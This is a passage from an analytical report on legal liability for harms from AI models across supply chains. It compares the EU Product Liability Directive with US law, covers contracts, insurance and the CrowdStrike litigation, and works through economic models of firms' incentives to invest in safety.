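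US employment discrimination laws apply mainly to employers, and Workday was not the applicants' employer. But in 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case against Workday to continue on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. She said that an employer who sorts applicants in a spreadsheet still makes the decision, whereas Workday's software allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others. In 2025 she conditionally allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants. AI Standard of Care, a website about AI liability, reports that Workday said 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its tools in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

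The agent theory depends on who performed the employer's task, not on where the bias came from. If a recruitment company built its software on another firm's foundation model, applicants could sue the recruitment company as the employer's agent. They would have more trouble suing the model's developer, because no employer had delegated anything to it.

### The insulin patient in Florida

In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila uses the rules on components and raw materials to decide when each firm in an AI supply chain should be liable. She proposes considering the firms' relative expertise, the stage where safety measures would be most efficient, the setting in which the system is used, whether suppliers should have foreseen the specific use and risk, and how far each firm participated in causing the harm. In a separate report for Mozilla (2025),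 she recommends starting with fault-based liability and applying stricter rules in some cases.

In the insulin example, these factors do not all point to the same firm. The developer knows more about models, and the German firm presumably knows more about diabetes. The vendor could have corrected the records most cheaply, by comparing them with the originals, while the German firm could have limited the harm most cheaply, by capping the dose. The medical setting called for caution from everyone who knew about it. The German firm certainly knew, but the developer may not have.

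Under section 5, the German firm is in the weakest position. It sold the finished app, and *Brocklesby* suggests it could not escape strict liability by showing the error came from its supplier. The developer is strictly liable if a court considers the model a product and finds it defective in itself. The developer did not help design the app, so the patient could not rely on substantial participation as a ground for liability.

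The vendor of the records is the hardest to hold liable. The Restatement's rule on contaminated raw materials seems to describe the vendor exactly, but American courts generally do not treat information as a product. The patient would probably have to prove that the vendor was careless and should have foreseen that its records might injure someone several firms down the supply chain.

The patient would have an easier case in Germany. The Directive lists software as a product, and a court there can presume a defect if the developer withholds evidence. In Florida, the patient would first have to argue that the claim was about the app's design rather than information on a screen. Courts in states with rules like California's might also reject a failure-to-warn claim if the developer had reasonably relied on an expert buyer to give the warning. The Directive has no separate defence of this kind.

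The choice of defendant also matters more in Florida than in Germany. If a jury set the patient's loss at $1 million and assigned 60% of the responsibility to the developer, the patient could generally collect only $400,000 from the German firm and would have to win against the developer to get the rest. In Germany, if both firms were liable, either would owe the patient the full amount.

American law reaches further than the Directive in one respect. If the model was sound but the developer's engineers had persuaded the German firm to leave out a dose limit, their participation in the design could make the developer liable under section 5. Under the Directive, a component manufacturer is liable only if its component was defective, so the patient would have to argue that the developer had become a manufacturer of the app itself or bring a fault claim under national law.

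## Shifting the loss between businesses: recourse, contracts and insurance

An injured person usually collects from the firm that is easiest to sue, which may not be the firm that caused the injury. Once the German firm has paid the insulin patient, it will want money from the American developer, and the developer may blame the vendor of the medical records. How much each firm recovers depends on national law, their contracts and their insurance.

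### Recourse under the Directive

Article 14 of the Directive gives a firm that has compensated the injured person a right of recourse against the other firms liable under Article 8. National law sets the details, including how to divide the loss. Under Germany's 1989 product liability act, each firm's share depended mainly on how far it had caused the damage, unless the firms had agreed otherwise.

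The German firm must therefore show that the developer was also liable, which requires proof that the model was defective. This could be harder for the firm than for the patient, because the Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions help a person who claims compensation for damage, and it is doubtful that they also help a manufacturer seeking reimbursement. A court might presume that the app was defective because the patient could not be expected to prove it, and then require the firm to prove, without a presumption, that the model was defective.

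The firm could respond that it now holds part of the patient's claim, with the presumptions attached. Article 5 lets anyone who has taken over the injured person's right bring the claim, and German law transfers a creditor's claim to a joint debtor who pays more than its share. Article 5 also lets a health insurer that pays the patient's hospital bills claim that money from the German firm or the developer.

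If the medical records fall outside the Directive, the developer has no right of recourse against the vendor under Article 14 and would have to rely on its purchase contract with the vendor.

### What a contract can change

Article 15 prevents any contract or national law from limiting what a liable firm owes the injured person. If the patient ticked a box accepting that the German firm is not responsible for wrong doses, the patient still has the same claim under the Directive. Under recital 56, national law should not set financial ceilings either. Germany's 1989 act capped liability at €85 million for all the personal injuries that a single defect caused. Damages from a contaminated model that thousands of patients use could conceivably exceed that.

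Article 15 protects only the injured person, so businesses can still divide the loss among themselves. Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek recourse from that firm if the software is defective. According to Recital 54, this supports innovation by small firms and does not harm the injured person, who can still claim full compensation from the manufacturer of the whole product.

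The software maker must be a small enterprise or a microenterprise when it places the component on the market. Under the EU's definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a three-person start-up that belongs to a large technology company does not qualify. A start-up with 20 staff when it releases its model still qualifies if it has 500 when the accident happens. If the German firm had bought its model from such a start-up and waived recourse, it would bear the patient's whole loss.

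It is less clear whether a large developer can obtain the same waiver, but the wording seems to leave it free to negotiate a waiver or a cap where national law permits. Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, and Article 15 prohibits limits only "in relation to the injured person". One could argue that Article 12(2) would be pointless if every company could obtain a waiver, but it still guarantees that national law will respect a small firm's waiver.

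German courts review standard terms even in contracts between businesses, and they often refuse to enforce a clause that limits liability for gross negligence or for breach of a central duty under the contract. A developer can reduce that risk by negotiating the clause individually or choosing another country's law.

Reed Smith advises companies to check their indemnity, contribution and recourse clauses before the new rules apply. It also recommends agreeing on who supplies safety updates and who must provide information for defending a claim. The German firm would badly need the developer to agree to provide this information, since it could hardly prove that the model was defective without the developer's test results.

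### Contribution, indemnity and economic loss in the US

Contribution is one of American law's two main ways of moving a loss between defendants. Like recourse, it lets a firm that has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. It matters less in Florida and other states where each defendant generally pays only its own share.

Indemnity moves the whole loss from one business to another. Many states give a right to indemnity to a seller that did nothing wrong, such as a shop that had to compensate a buyer for faulty wiring in a sealed toaster. Businesses also create indemnities by contract, which can move a loss in either direction along the supply chain, including from a large supplier to a small customer.

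Both rules concern money that a firm has paid to someone else. The main obstacle to recovering a firm's own financial losses is the economic loss rule, which generally requires a business to claim for purely financial loss in contract, not in tort. If a defective charger burns down a shop, the owner can sue the charger's manufacturer in tort for the building. If the charger just stops working and the shop loses a week's sales, the owner can normally claim only under the purchase contract. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court applied this reasoning to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, because it saw no reason to give commercial buyers more protection than they had bargained for.

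States apply the rule differently, but it affects most of what an integrator could lose from a contaminated model. The German firm might have to refund customers, replace the model and retest the app, which are all financial losses. Its claim for contribution towards the patient's damages is different because that payment stems from a bodily injury.

### What developers promise their customers

The contract therefore decides most disputes between a developer and an integrator. In its commercial terms of 17 June 2025, Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of its models, or the models' output, infringes intellectual property rights. It makes no similar promise for injuries. The terms give no general warranty on the service, exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous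 12 months. This limit does not apply to the indemnities.

OpenAI's business terms of 14 November 2023, since replaced, had much the same structure. OpenAI promised that its services would broadly match their documentation, and it covered customers against intellectual property claims, including claims about its training data. It limited its liability to 12 months' fees. Customers had to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the applications they had built. Under those terms, an integrator whose app injured a patient would have had no indemnity from OpenAI and might have had to indemnify OpenAI instead.

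Open-weight licences usually offer even less. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, dated 5 April 2025, supplies them "as is" and excludes indirect damages under every theory of liability, expressly including product liability. It also requires users and distributors to indemnify Meta against resulting third-party claims. The German firm could not have accepted it anyway, because Meta's accompanying policy withheld the models from companies based in the EU. Other developers release weights under the Apache 2.0 licence of 2004, which excludes warranties and liability as far as the law allows but does not generally require users to indemnify the developer.

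A large customer may negotiate better terms than these. The indemnities probably cover copyright because copyright holders were already suing developers when the indemnities appeared, and customers worried that they would be next. Suits over injuries came later and have so far mostly concerned the developers' own chatbots.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

No court has yet had to apply a developer's liability cap to a large loss from a faulty AI model. The closest case concerns ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that runs on its customers' computers. The update crashed more than eight million Windows machines. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, had to reset 40,000 servers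 by hand.

Delta put its out-of-pocket losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and a product defect, among other things (Delta Air Lines, 2024). CrowdStrike blamed the airline's outdated systems for its slow recovery and said that Delta had refused help. ASIS International reports that CrowdStrike also sued in federal court, asking for a ruling that it owed only what the contract provided.

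That contract, from June 2022, capped each company's liability and excluded indirect and consequential damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the cap to limit any award to "single-digit millions of dollars". If he is right, Delta would recover no more than about 2% of the loss it claims. CrowdStrike also argued, in a filing quoted by NBC Philadelphia, that the economic loss rule prevented Delta from turning a contract dispute into a tort claim.

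Delta withdrew its product liability claim before the judge ruled. On 16 May 2025, the judge allowed the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass to continue. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer, and that CrowdStrike installed the update even though Delta had opted out of automatic updates. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge dismissed the fraud claim. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that she allowed a narrower fraud claim about a promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door". The Star's account fits the ruling better, because in the passage CRN quotes, the judge rejects only claims about statements made before the contract.

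The surviving claims matter because Georgia courts generally do not let a company use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence. If Delta proves gross negligence, the cap may not apply. But the judge was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule, observing that both companies were sophisticated and could have written a different contract. Her ruling also came at a stage when Georgia courts dismiss a claim only if they are certain it cannot succeed, so the ruling is weak evidence of who will win.

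CrowdStrike reported that the two sides in the case were still exchanging evidence when it filed its accounts for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026. The outage has been expensive for CrowdStrike even without a judgment for Delta. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* gives its related expenses, after insurance, as $60 million in the year to January 2025, $118 million in the following year and $18 million in the next three months.

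A federal court in Texas dismissed airline passengers' suit against the software company CrowdStrike over a mass outage in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. The trial judge reasoned that suppliers exposed to such claims would charge more for their services, according to Kay in *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. In January 2026 another federal judge let passengers pursue some previously dismissed claims against Delta, according to Caulder (2026) in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*. Delta may therefore have to compensate its customers without recovering much from CrowdStrike.

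An integrator that relies on a hosted model is in a similar position, because the developer can replace the model overnight. If the new version broke thousands of apps but injured no one, the Directive would not help the apps' makers, since it compensates only natural persons. American businesses would face the same cap and the same economic loss rule as Delta. They might also have less evidence of gross negligence, because a developer has probably tested its model on far more than one question.

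### What insurers exclude and what they offer

A business that cannot recover its loss from a supplier may still be able to claim on its own insurance. Until recently most liability policies did not mention AI, so an insurer generally had to treat an injury involving AI like any other. This has begun to change. In January 2026 the American company Verisk, whose standard wordings many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

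| Form | Policy it modifies | What it excludes if generative AI caused it |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

These forms are optional for insurers. The first and third would hurt the seller of an insulin app in Florida most, because they remove cover for the kind of harm the patient suffered. The seller might argue that an app that returns a single number is not generative AI, but that argument looks weak if a foundation model composes the answer. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI. It is for policies that protect directors and professional firms,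 and those policies mainly concern financial claims.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In April 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began to offer a liability policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected. If the insurer defines expected performance as the model's accuracy at the start and pays when accuracy falls, the policy might cover a backdoor that someone activates later, but it might not cover a wrong insulin dose that the model had learned before the first test, because the model's accuracy never changed.

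An insurance policy does not guarantee payment. United Airlines claimed on its cyber insurance for business it lost in the CrowdStrike outage. Romero (2026), in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, reports that one of the airline's insurers went to court to avoid paying. The insurer argues that third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. An integrator therefore has reason to check how a settlement with its developer would affect its insurance before agreeing to it.

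In Europe, medical device manufacturers must already arrange financial cover proportionate to their size and their devices' risks, so the German firm would probably have some insurance. Reed Smith recommends checking whether existing policies cover the harms the Directive adds, such as data loss and psychological injury. The Directive requires the European Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance, but the first report is not due until December 2030.

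### The insulin example with a cap

Suppose a German court awards the patient €2 million and finds both firms liable. Between them, it assigns 60% of the responsibility to the developer, whose model contained the error, and 40% to the German firm, which could have limited the dose. Their contract caps the developer's liability to the firm at €100,000, the amount the firm paid the developer in the year before the accident. The table shows who bears the loss, leaving aside insurance and legal costs. Where the firm is insolvent, the patient is assumed to collect only €300,000 from it. In the last two rows, a Florida jury is assumed to reach the same figures, and the firm has not promised to indemnify the developer.

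| Situation | German firm bears | Developer bears | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, no cap | €800,000 | €1,200,000 | €0 |
| Germany, cap, patient collects from the firm | €1,900,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
| Germany, cap, patient collects from the developer | €800,000 | €1,200,000 | €0 |
| The same, but the firm promised to indemnify the developer | €2,000,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Germany, cap, firm insolvent | €300,000 | €1,700,000 | €0 |
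| Florida, both firms solvent | €800,000 | €1,200,000 | €0 |
| Florida, firm insolvent | €300,000 | €1,200,000 | €500,000 |

In the second row, the German firm pays the patient €2 million and would be entitled to €1.2 million from the developer, but the cap reduces this to €100,000. The firm therefore bears 95% of the loss, although the court held it only 40% responsible.

The third row differs only because the patient chose to collect from the developer. The cap limits what the developer owes the firm, but it does not oblige the firm to repay the developer more than its own 40% share. The developer could argue that both sides understood the cap as fixing the developer's final share, and a court might agree. An indemnity like the one in OpenAI's 2023 terms would protect the developer more reliably, because the firm would have to reimburse it for claims about the app.

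A small firm could hardly pay €1.9 million, so the second row may be unrealistic. The firm would probably become insolvent, and the patient would claim the remaining €1.7 million from the developer. Article 15 prevents the developer from using the cap against the patient, and an indemnity from an insolvent firm is worth very little. The cap therefore protects the developer well only while its customer has enough money or insurance to pay. But if the patient could not prove that the model was defective, the developer would owe nothing and the patient would not recover the €1.7 million.

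Insurance changes the result more than the cap does. If the German firm has a policy that pays up to €1 million for such injuries, its insurer covers half the award, and the firm may survive. The insurer can pursue the developer in the firm's place, but only up to the same €100,000 limit. If the firm becomes insolvent anyway, German law entitles the patient to the insurance money ahead of the firm's other creditors. If the policy excludes AI, the insurer would pay nothing towards the award.

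The vendor, which made the original mistake, does not appear in the table. A developer that has paid €1.7 million could sue the vendor for breach of contract if the vendor had promised accurate records. But data vendors can cap their liability too, and if the contract set the cap at a purchase price of €50,000, the vendor would pay at most 2.5% of the patient's damages.

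## What liability does to spending on safety

The rules on who pays after an accident also affect what firms spend to prevent one. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do so is to place the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to pay for precautions only if they cost less than the harm they prevent.

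Several parties can often reduce the same risk. The economist Steven Shavell analysed accidents of this kind in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If drivers always pay for the accidents they cause, pedestrians have no financial reason to look before crossing. If drivers pay only when they were careless, they drive carefully to avoid paying, and pedestrians look because they bear the loss from accidents that still happen. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, warn that leaving out any party able to reduce the harm can encourage that party to spend too little on preventing it.

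### One filter or twenty tests

Suppose a developer trains a model on medical records that may be contaminated and supplies it to 20 integrators. If nobody takes precautions, each integrator's app has a 4% chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm (the probability times the amount of harm) is $400,000 per app and $8 million in total.

The developer can filter the records once for $100,000, which cuts the chance to 1% for every app. Each integrator can also test its own app for $150,000, which on its own cuts the chance to 2%. Both precautions together cut it to 0.5%.

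| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Filtering only | $0.1 million | $2.0 million | $2.1 million |
| Testing only | $3.0 million | $4.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Both | $3.1 million | $1.0 million | $4.1 million |

Filtering alone is the best choice. Adding the tests would prevent another $1 million of harm but would cost $3 million.

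Suppose only the integrators are liable and the developer does not filter. An integrator that does nothing expects to pay $400,000 in damages. If it tests, it expects to pay $200,000 in damages and $150,000 for the tests, so testing saves it $50,000. All 20 integrators therefore test, and their damages and testing costs total $7 million. Each decision is sensible, but together the integrators and the people they injure are $4.9 million worse off than if the developer had filtered.

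The developer would filter if it were liable for all of the loss or only a small part. With a 4% share, filtering would save it at least $120,000 in expected damages, whether or not the integrators tested. The integrators would still bear the other 96% but would stop testing, because testing an app built on a filtered model prevents only $50,000 of harm.

In the insulin example, the vendor might be able to correct the records even more cheaply than the developer. But the Directive probably doesn't cover the vendor, so the vendor has no financial reason to check them unless the developer's purchase contract provides one.

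### Paying for a filter that nobody can see

The integrators could in theory solve the problem themselves by paying the developer to filter. Each bears $350,000 with an unfiltered model, but with a filtered one it would stop testing and bear only $100,000. The filter is therefore worth $250,000 to each integrator and $5 million to all of them, while the developer needs only $5,000 from each to cover its cost. The economist Ronald Coase made the general point in 1960 that people who can bargain without cost will reach the efficient result whichever of them the law holds liable.

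This works only if buyers can tell a filtered model from an unfiltered one. A developer that keeps its training data secret could collect the extra $5,000 from each integrator and skip the filter. Integrators that expect this will refuse to pay more and will keep testing. An honest developer then cannot recover the cost of its filter, even though every customer would pay for a filter it could verify.

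An independent audit of the data could restore the bargain. A warranty under which the developer pays if the records are wrong could also restore it, because only a developer that had filtered could offer one cheaply. But contracts usually cap liability, which would weaken the warranty. If the developer owed each integrator at most $100,000, filtering would reduce its expected payments by only $60,000, which is less than the filter costs.

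### When both firms should act

Filtering and testing together become the cheapest option if each test costs $50,000 instead of $150,000 and the two precautions together cut the chance of harm to 0.1%. The total cost, counting both precautions and expected harm, is still $2.1 million for filtering alone and is now $5 million for testing alone. Doing both costs $1.3 million, with $1.1 million spent on precautions and $200,000 of expected harm. Once the developer has filtered, each test costs $50,000 and reduces expected harm by $90,000.

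Placing the whole loss on one side no longer works. If only the developer is liable, it filters, but the integrators have no reason to test. The developer could require tests in its contracts, but it would struggle to check whether the integrators had tested properly. If only the integrators are liable, they test, but the developer has no reason to filter.

An equal split does not work either. An integrator that bears half the loss saves only $45,000 by testing, so it does not test. It would test only if it bore more than about 56% of the loss. The developer would filter even if it bore only 3%, because its one filter protects 20 apps. The best fixed split therefore leaves most of the loss with the integrators, although filtering prevents more harm than testing. A court that divided the loss according to who caused the flaw might instead put most of it on the developer. With the 60/40 division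 from the insulin example, the integrator would save only $36,000 by testing, so it would not test.

Courts can avoid this problem by making each firm's share depend on what it did. Suppose an integrator that skips the tests must bear the whole loss from its app if the developer has filtered. The integrator would then face $100,000 of expected damages if it skipped the tests, so it prefers to spend $50,000 on testing. The developer would face $4 million of expected damages if it skipped the filter while the integrators tested, so it filters.

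Under a negligence rule, a court has to know which precautions were worthwhile and whether each firm took them. Williams and colleagues think claimants would struggle to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care, because claimants know so little about how firms use foundation models. Tort law also develops slowly, which may weaken the incentive to spend on safety in a field where the useful precautions change every year. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first substantive standards.

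Liability also affects how many risky products firms offer. Even after filtering and testing, each app causes $10,000 of expected harm. Under a negligence rule, careful firms do not pay for that harm, so an app worth only $6,000 to its users may stay on the market. Strict liability would remove that app, but it can also remove a useful product if the benefits go to people who do not pay for them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives this as one reason to prefer negligence for foundation models.

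### When a weak rule reduces safety

In the worked example, each precaution has a fixed cost and effect, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models firms that choose how much safety to provide. A developer first sets the technology's level of safety, and a specialist, which corresponds to an integrator, can then raise it. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for either firm or both.

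In the simplest version, β₀ is the developer's level of safety and β₁ is the final level. If the firms split the revenue equally, their profits are:

- developer: ½β₁ − β₀²
- specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are the costs, so doubling safety quadruples the cost. Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, the final safety level is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist receives 0.245 in revenue and spends about 0.240, so it still makes a small profit. The developer receives 0.245 at no cost, more than it earned before. The rule has reduced safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

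That reduction is tiny, but a lower minimum can cause a larger one. By the same calculation, a minimum of 0.40 reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.40. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by ignoring it and contributing 0.25 as before, so safety stays at 0.50. A minimum above 0.50 cannot reduce safety, because any product that meets it is safer than before. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version, whenever both firms receive part of the revenue, some weak minimum imposed only on the specialist reduces safety.

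Rules for both firms can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final level doubles to 1 and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The rules make both firms' commitments credible. A promise alone would not work, because the specialist would earn more by contributing less than it had agreed once the developer had invested.

These results depend on several assumptions:

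- Customers pay more for a safer product.
- The specialist can see how safe the developer's model is.
- Both firms' work adds up on a single scale of safety.
- The costs follow the squared form, although Laufer and colleagues expect similar results for some other forms.
- Firms obey the rules or leave the market.

A second version of the model adds performance as something the firms can invest in, and weak rules can backfire there too.

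The model includes no injured people or lawsuits, so it does not directly describe liability. Strict liability differs from a minimum standard because an integrator still pays for any remaining harm, whatever standard it has met. A weak minimum standard is more like a negligence rule that lets an integrator avoid liability by running a few simple tests. If the developer is not liable under that rule, the developer may leave safety to its customers, as it does in the model.

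*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found no such backfiring. It models one provider and several competing downstream firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and both sides can reduce it by collecting data for safety training. In this model, a safety minimum for the downstream firms never causes the provider to invest less. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost assumptions and to the fact that they did not model competition and bargaining directly. A minimum could therefore backfire depending on the market, but neither model has been fitted to data from real AI companies.

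Tsoy's provider may still invest too little, because it negotiates its fees after investing and so receives only part of the value it creates. In the first worked example, filtering is worth $5 million to the integrators. If the developer could obtain a tenth of that, $500,000, in higher fees, it would buy the $100,000 filter but refuse one that cost $600,000, even though that one would also be worthwhile.

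In one of Tsoy's extensions, if the law moves part of an existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount and nobody's safety investment changes. This result assumes that the provider and each firm can agree on how much safety work the firm will do. This is the same bargaining argument as before, and it fails where firms cannot observe each other's work. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks.

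### The suppliers who stopped selling

The best evidence on liability within a supply chain comes from medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American producer of jaw-joint implants. Surgeons began to notice that the implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone. Facing many lawsuits, Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer for the implants.

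Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits from 1,605 patients and their spouses (Galasso and Luo, 2019, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*). It won every case that went to trial, but doing so took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Implants were a negligible part of many of these companies' business. Some suppliers that kept selling demanded indemnities and proof that their customers had enough insurance to honour them.

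Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patenting in implant technologies with patenting in other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the original problems had occurred. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew.

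To check whether a fall in demand from frightened patients could explain the pattern, Galasso and Luo compared American firms with foreign ones, which faced similar demand but had better access to foreign polymer suppliers. American firms' implant patenting fell relative to their foreign competitors'. Companies moving their research from implants to other devices could account for at most 17% of the effect. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not fall significantly, and the result is the same in the version published in 2022.

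Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It protects companies that supply materials or parts for implants, unless they also make or sell the implant or their material fails to meet the contract's specifications. It also lets them have lawsuits dismissed early, which was important because DuPont's problem had been the cost of defending lawsuits rather than losing them. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo call this analysis illustrative because they did not isolate the Act's effect from other changes.

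The fall in patenting did not necessarily leave patients worse off overall. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at no less than $4.1 billion a year, but that estimate omits the benefit of any failures avoided.

Galasso and Luo's other work is more favourable to liability. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) examined lawsuits over medical devices in general. It found that fewer new products appeared in the categories that attracted lawsuits, but it found no slowdown in the firms' patenting and some evidence that litigation led them to develop safer devices. Galasso and Luo also found in 2017 that medical device patenting fell in US states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. The implant case therefore seems to be an exception that arose under particular conditions.

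### From polymers to foundation models

Galasso and Luo name two of those conditions: the harm is hard to predict, and many customers are small firms likely to go bankrupt when claims exceed their value. They suggest that both could arise in AI. Like a polymer, a foundation model also serves many industries. A developer that earned little from medical apps might reasonably decide that they were not worth the risk of a lawsuit. It could then ban medical use in its terms, and the German firm would have to find another model.

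The German firm would probably find a replacement foundation model more easily than the implant makers found another polymer. Witnesses told a Senate hearing in 1994 that many implant materials had no alternative supplier, and that finding and approving a substitute was very expensive. By contrast, several companies sell foundation models, and others release weights for download. But if every large developer withdrew from medicine for the same reason, competition between them would not give the firm a replacement.

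The most important difference is that in the insulin example the model itself contains the error, while DuPont's polymer was an ordinary industrial material that Vitek chose to put in people's jaws. The model's developer could have reduced the risk by filtering its data. Liability therefore gives the developer a reason to prevent the harm, whereas it would mostly have encouraged DuPont to stop selling.

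A law for AI modelled on the 1998 Act would therefore have to distinguish between the two situations, as the Act does with its exception for materials that fail their specifications. A laboratory can check a polymer against its chemical specification, but few contracts for a foundation model specify how often it may give a wrong insulin dose. The exception would rarely apply to AI unless developers began to promise more in their contracts.

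### When testing creates evidence

If a firm tests its product and finds a flaw, a claimant may later use the results to show that the firm knew about it. In the US, such evidence can also support punitive damages. Suppose that in the second worked example the developer has filtered and only the integrators are liable. Without tests, each app causes $100,000 of expected harm. If claimants can prove only half of their cases, its integrator expects to pay $50,000.

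Testing would cost the integrator $50,000 and leave $5,000 in expected damages, for a total of $55,000. Weak enforcement already makes testing unprofitable. If the test records also enabled every remaining claimant to win, the total would rise to $60,000. The integrator would skip the tests, even though each one prevents far more harm than it costs.

One answer is to make missing records costly too. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. If a court presumed a defect whenever a firm lacked proper records, an integrator that did no testing would lose every case and expect to pay $100,000. It would then rather spend $60,000 on tests and the remaining claims.

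The Directive's presumption against firms that withhold evidence is only a partial remedy, because a firm that never ran a test has no results to withhold. This gap is smaller for medical devices and other products that firms are legally required to test.

Liability can also discourage firms from investigating risks that nobody yet understands. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for the most advanced models, because society depends heavily on their developers to discover the dangers. He concludes that liability after the event is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, and he wants regulation to make developers investigate properly.

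A firm's incentive to avoid learning about risks depends on the liability rule. Where a firm must warn only of risks it knew or could have known about, as in California, it may gain from leaving a difficult question unexamined. Under strict liability, a firm pays whether or not it knew of a flaw, so finding and correcting the flaw early saves it money. Ignorance does not help a firm use the Directive's development risk defence either, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered.

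Even strict liability gives a firm less reason to publish the safety problems it finds. If a developer announces that its model misjudges insulin doses for one rare pattern, integrators can protect their patients, but injured people also learn whom to sue. Secrecy makes the bargaining problem worse, because integrators can pay more for a safer model only if they know which one is safer. A rule that kept safety reports out of court would encourage disclosure, but it would also deprive claimants of some of the evidence they need most.

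### Firms with too little to lose

A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a very large judgment may have little effect on a small company. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Suppose an integrator in the second example has assets of $1 million. With a filtered model, it has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, but it can lose only $1 million, so its expected loss is $10,000 instead of $100,000. Testing would reduce that expected loss by $9,000 but cost $50,000. Only an integrator with more than about $5.6 million to lose would test.

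The problem is worse if the law allows large companies to leave risky work to small ones. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that American companies had done this in response to liability for long-term hazards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of judgment-proof companies in environmental liability, and evidence that compulsory insurance can improve the results. It cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower (2019) of an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas. Environmental outcomes improved among small producers, some of which left the market.

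The insurance has to be compulsory because a firm with few assets has little reason to buy insurance to protect them. An insurer that would have to pay the whole $10 million could charge $90,000 more to cover an untested app than a tested one, which would make the $50,000 test worthwhile. This works only if the insurer can judge the tests. Requiring insurance would also shut small firms out of the market if insurers refused to cover AI, as the new optional exclusions allow.

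Joint and several liability is another solution, because it makes the developer of a defective model pay if its customer cannot. This gives the developer a reason to choose its customers carefully and ask for proof of insurance, as the remaining polymer suppliers did. But a developer that must defend itself against claims over every insolvent customer's product is also in DuPont's position, and may decide not to supply small firms at all.

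### Free models and the fear of lawsuits

Developers that give their models away are the most likely to withdraw. In the first worked example, $2 million of expected harm remains even after a developer filters its data. A developer that sells access and is strictly liable for all of that harm can charge each integrator an extra $105,000 to cover the damages and the filter. One that releases weights for free has no such income, and it cannot recall the model if it discovers a flaw.

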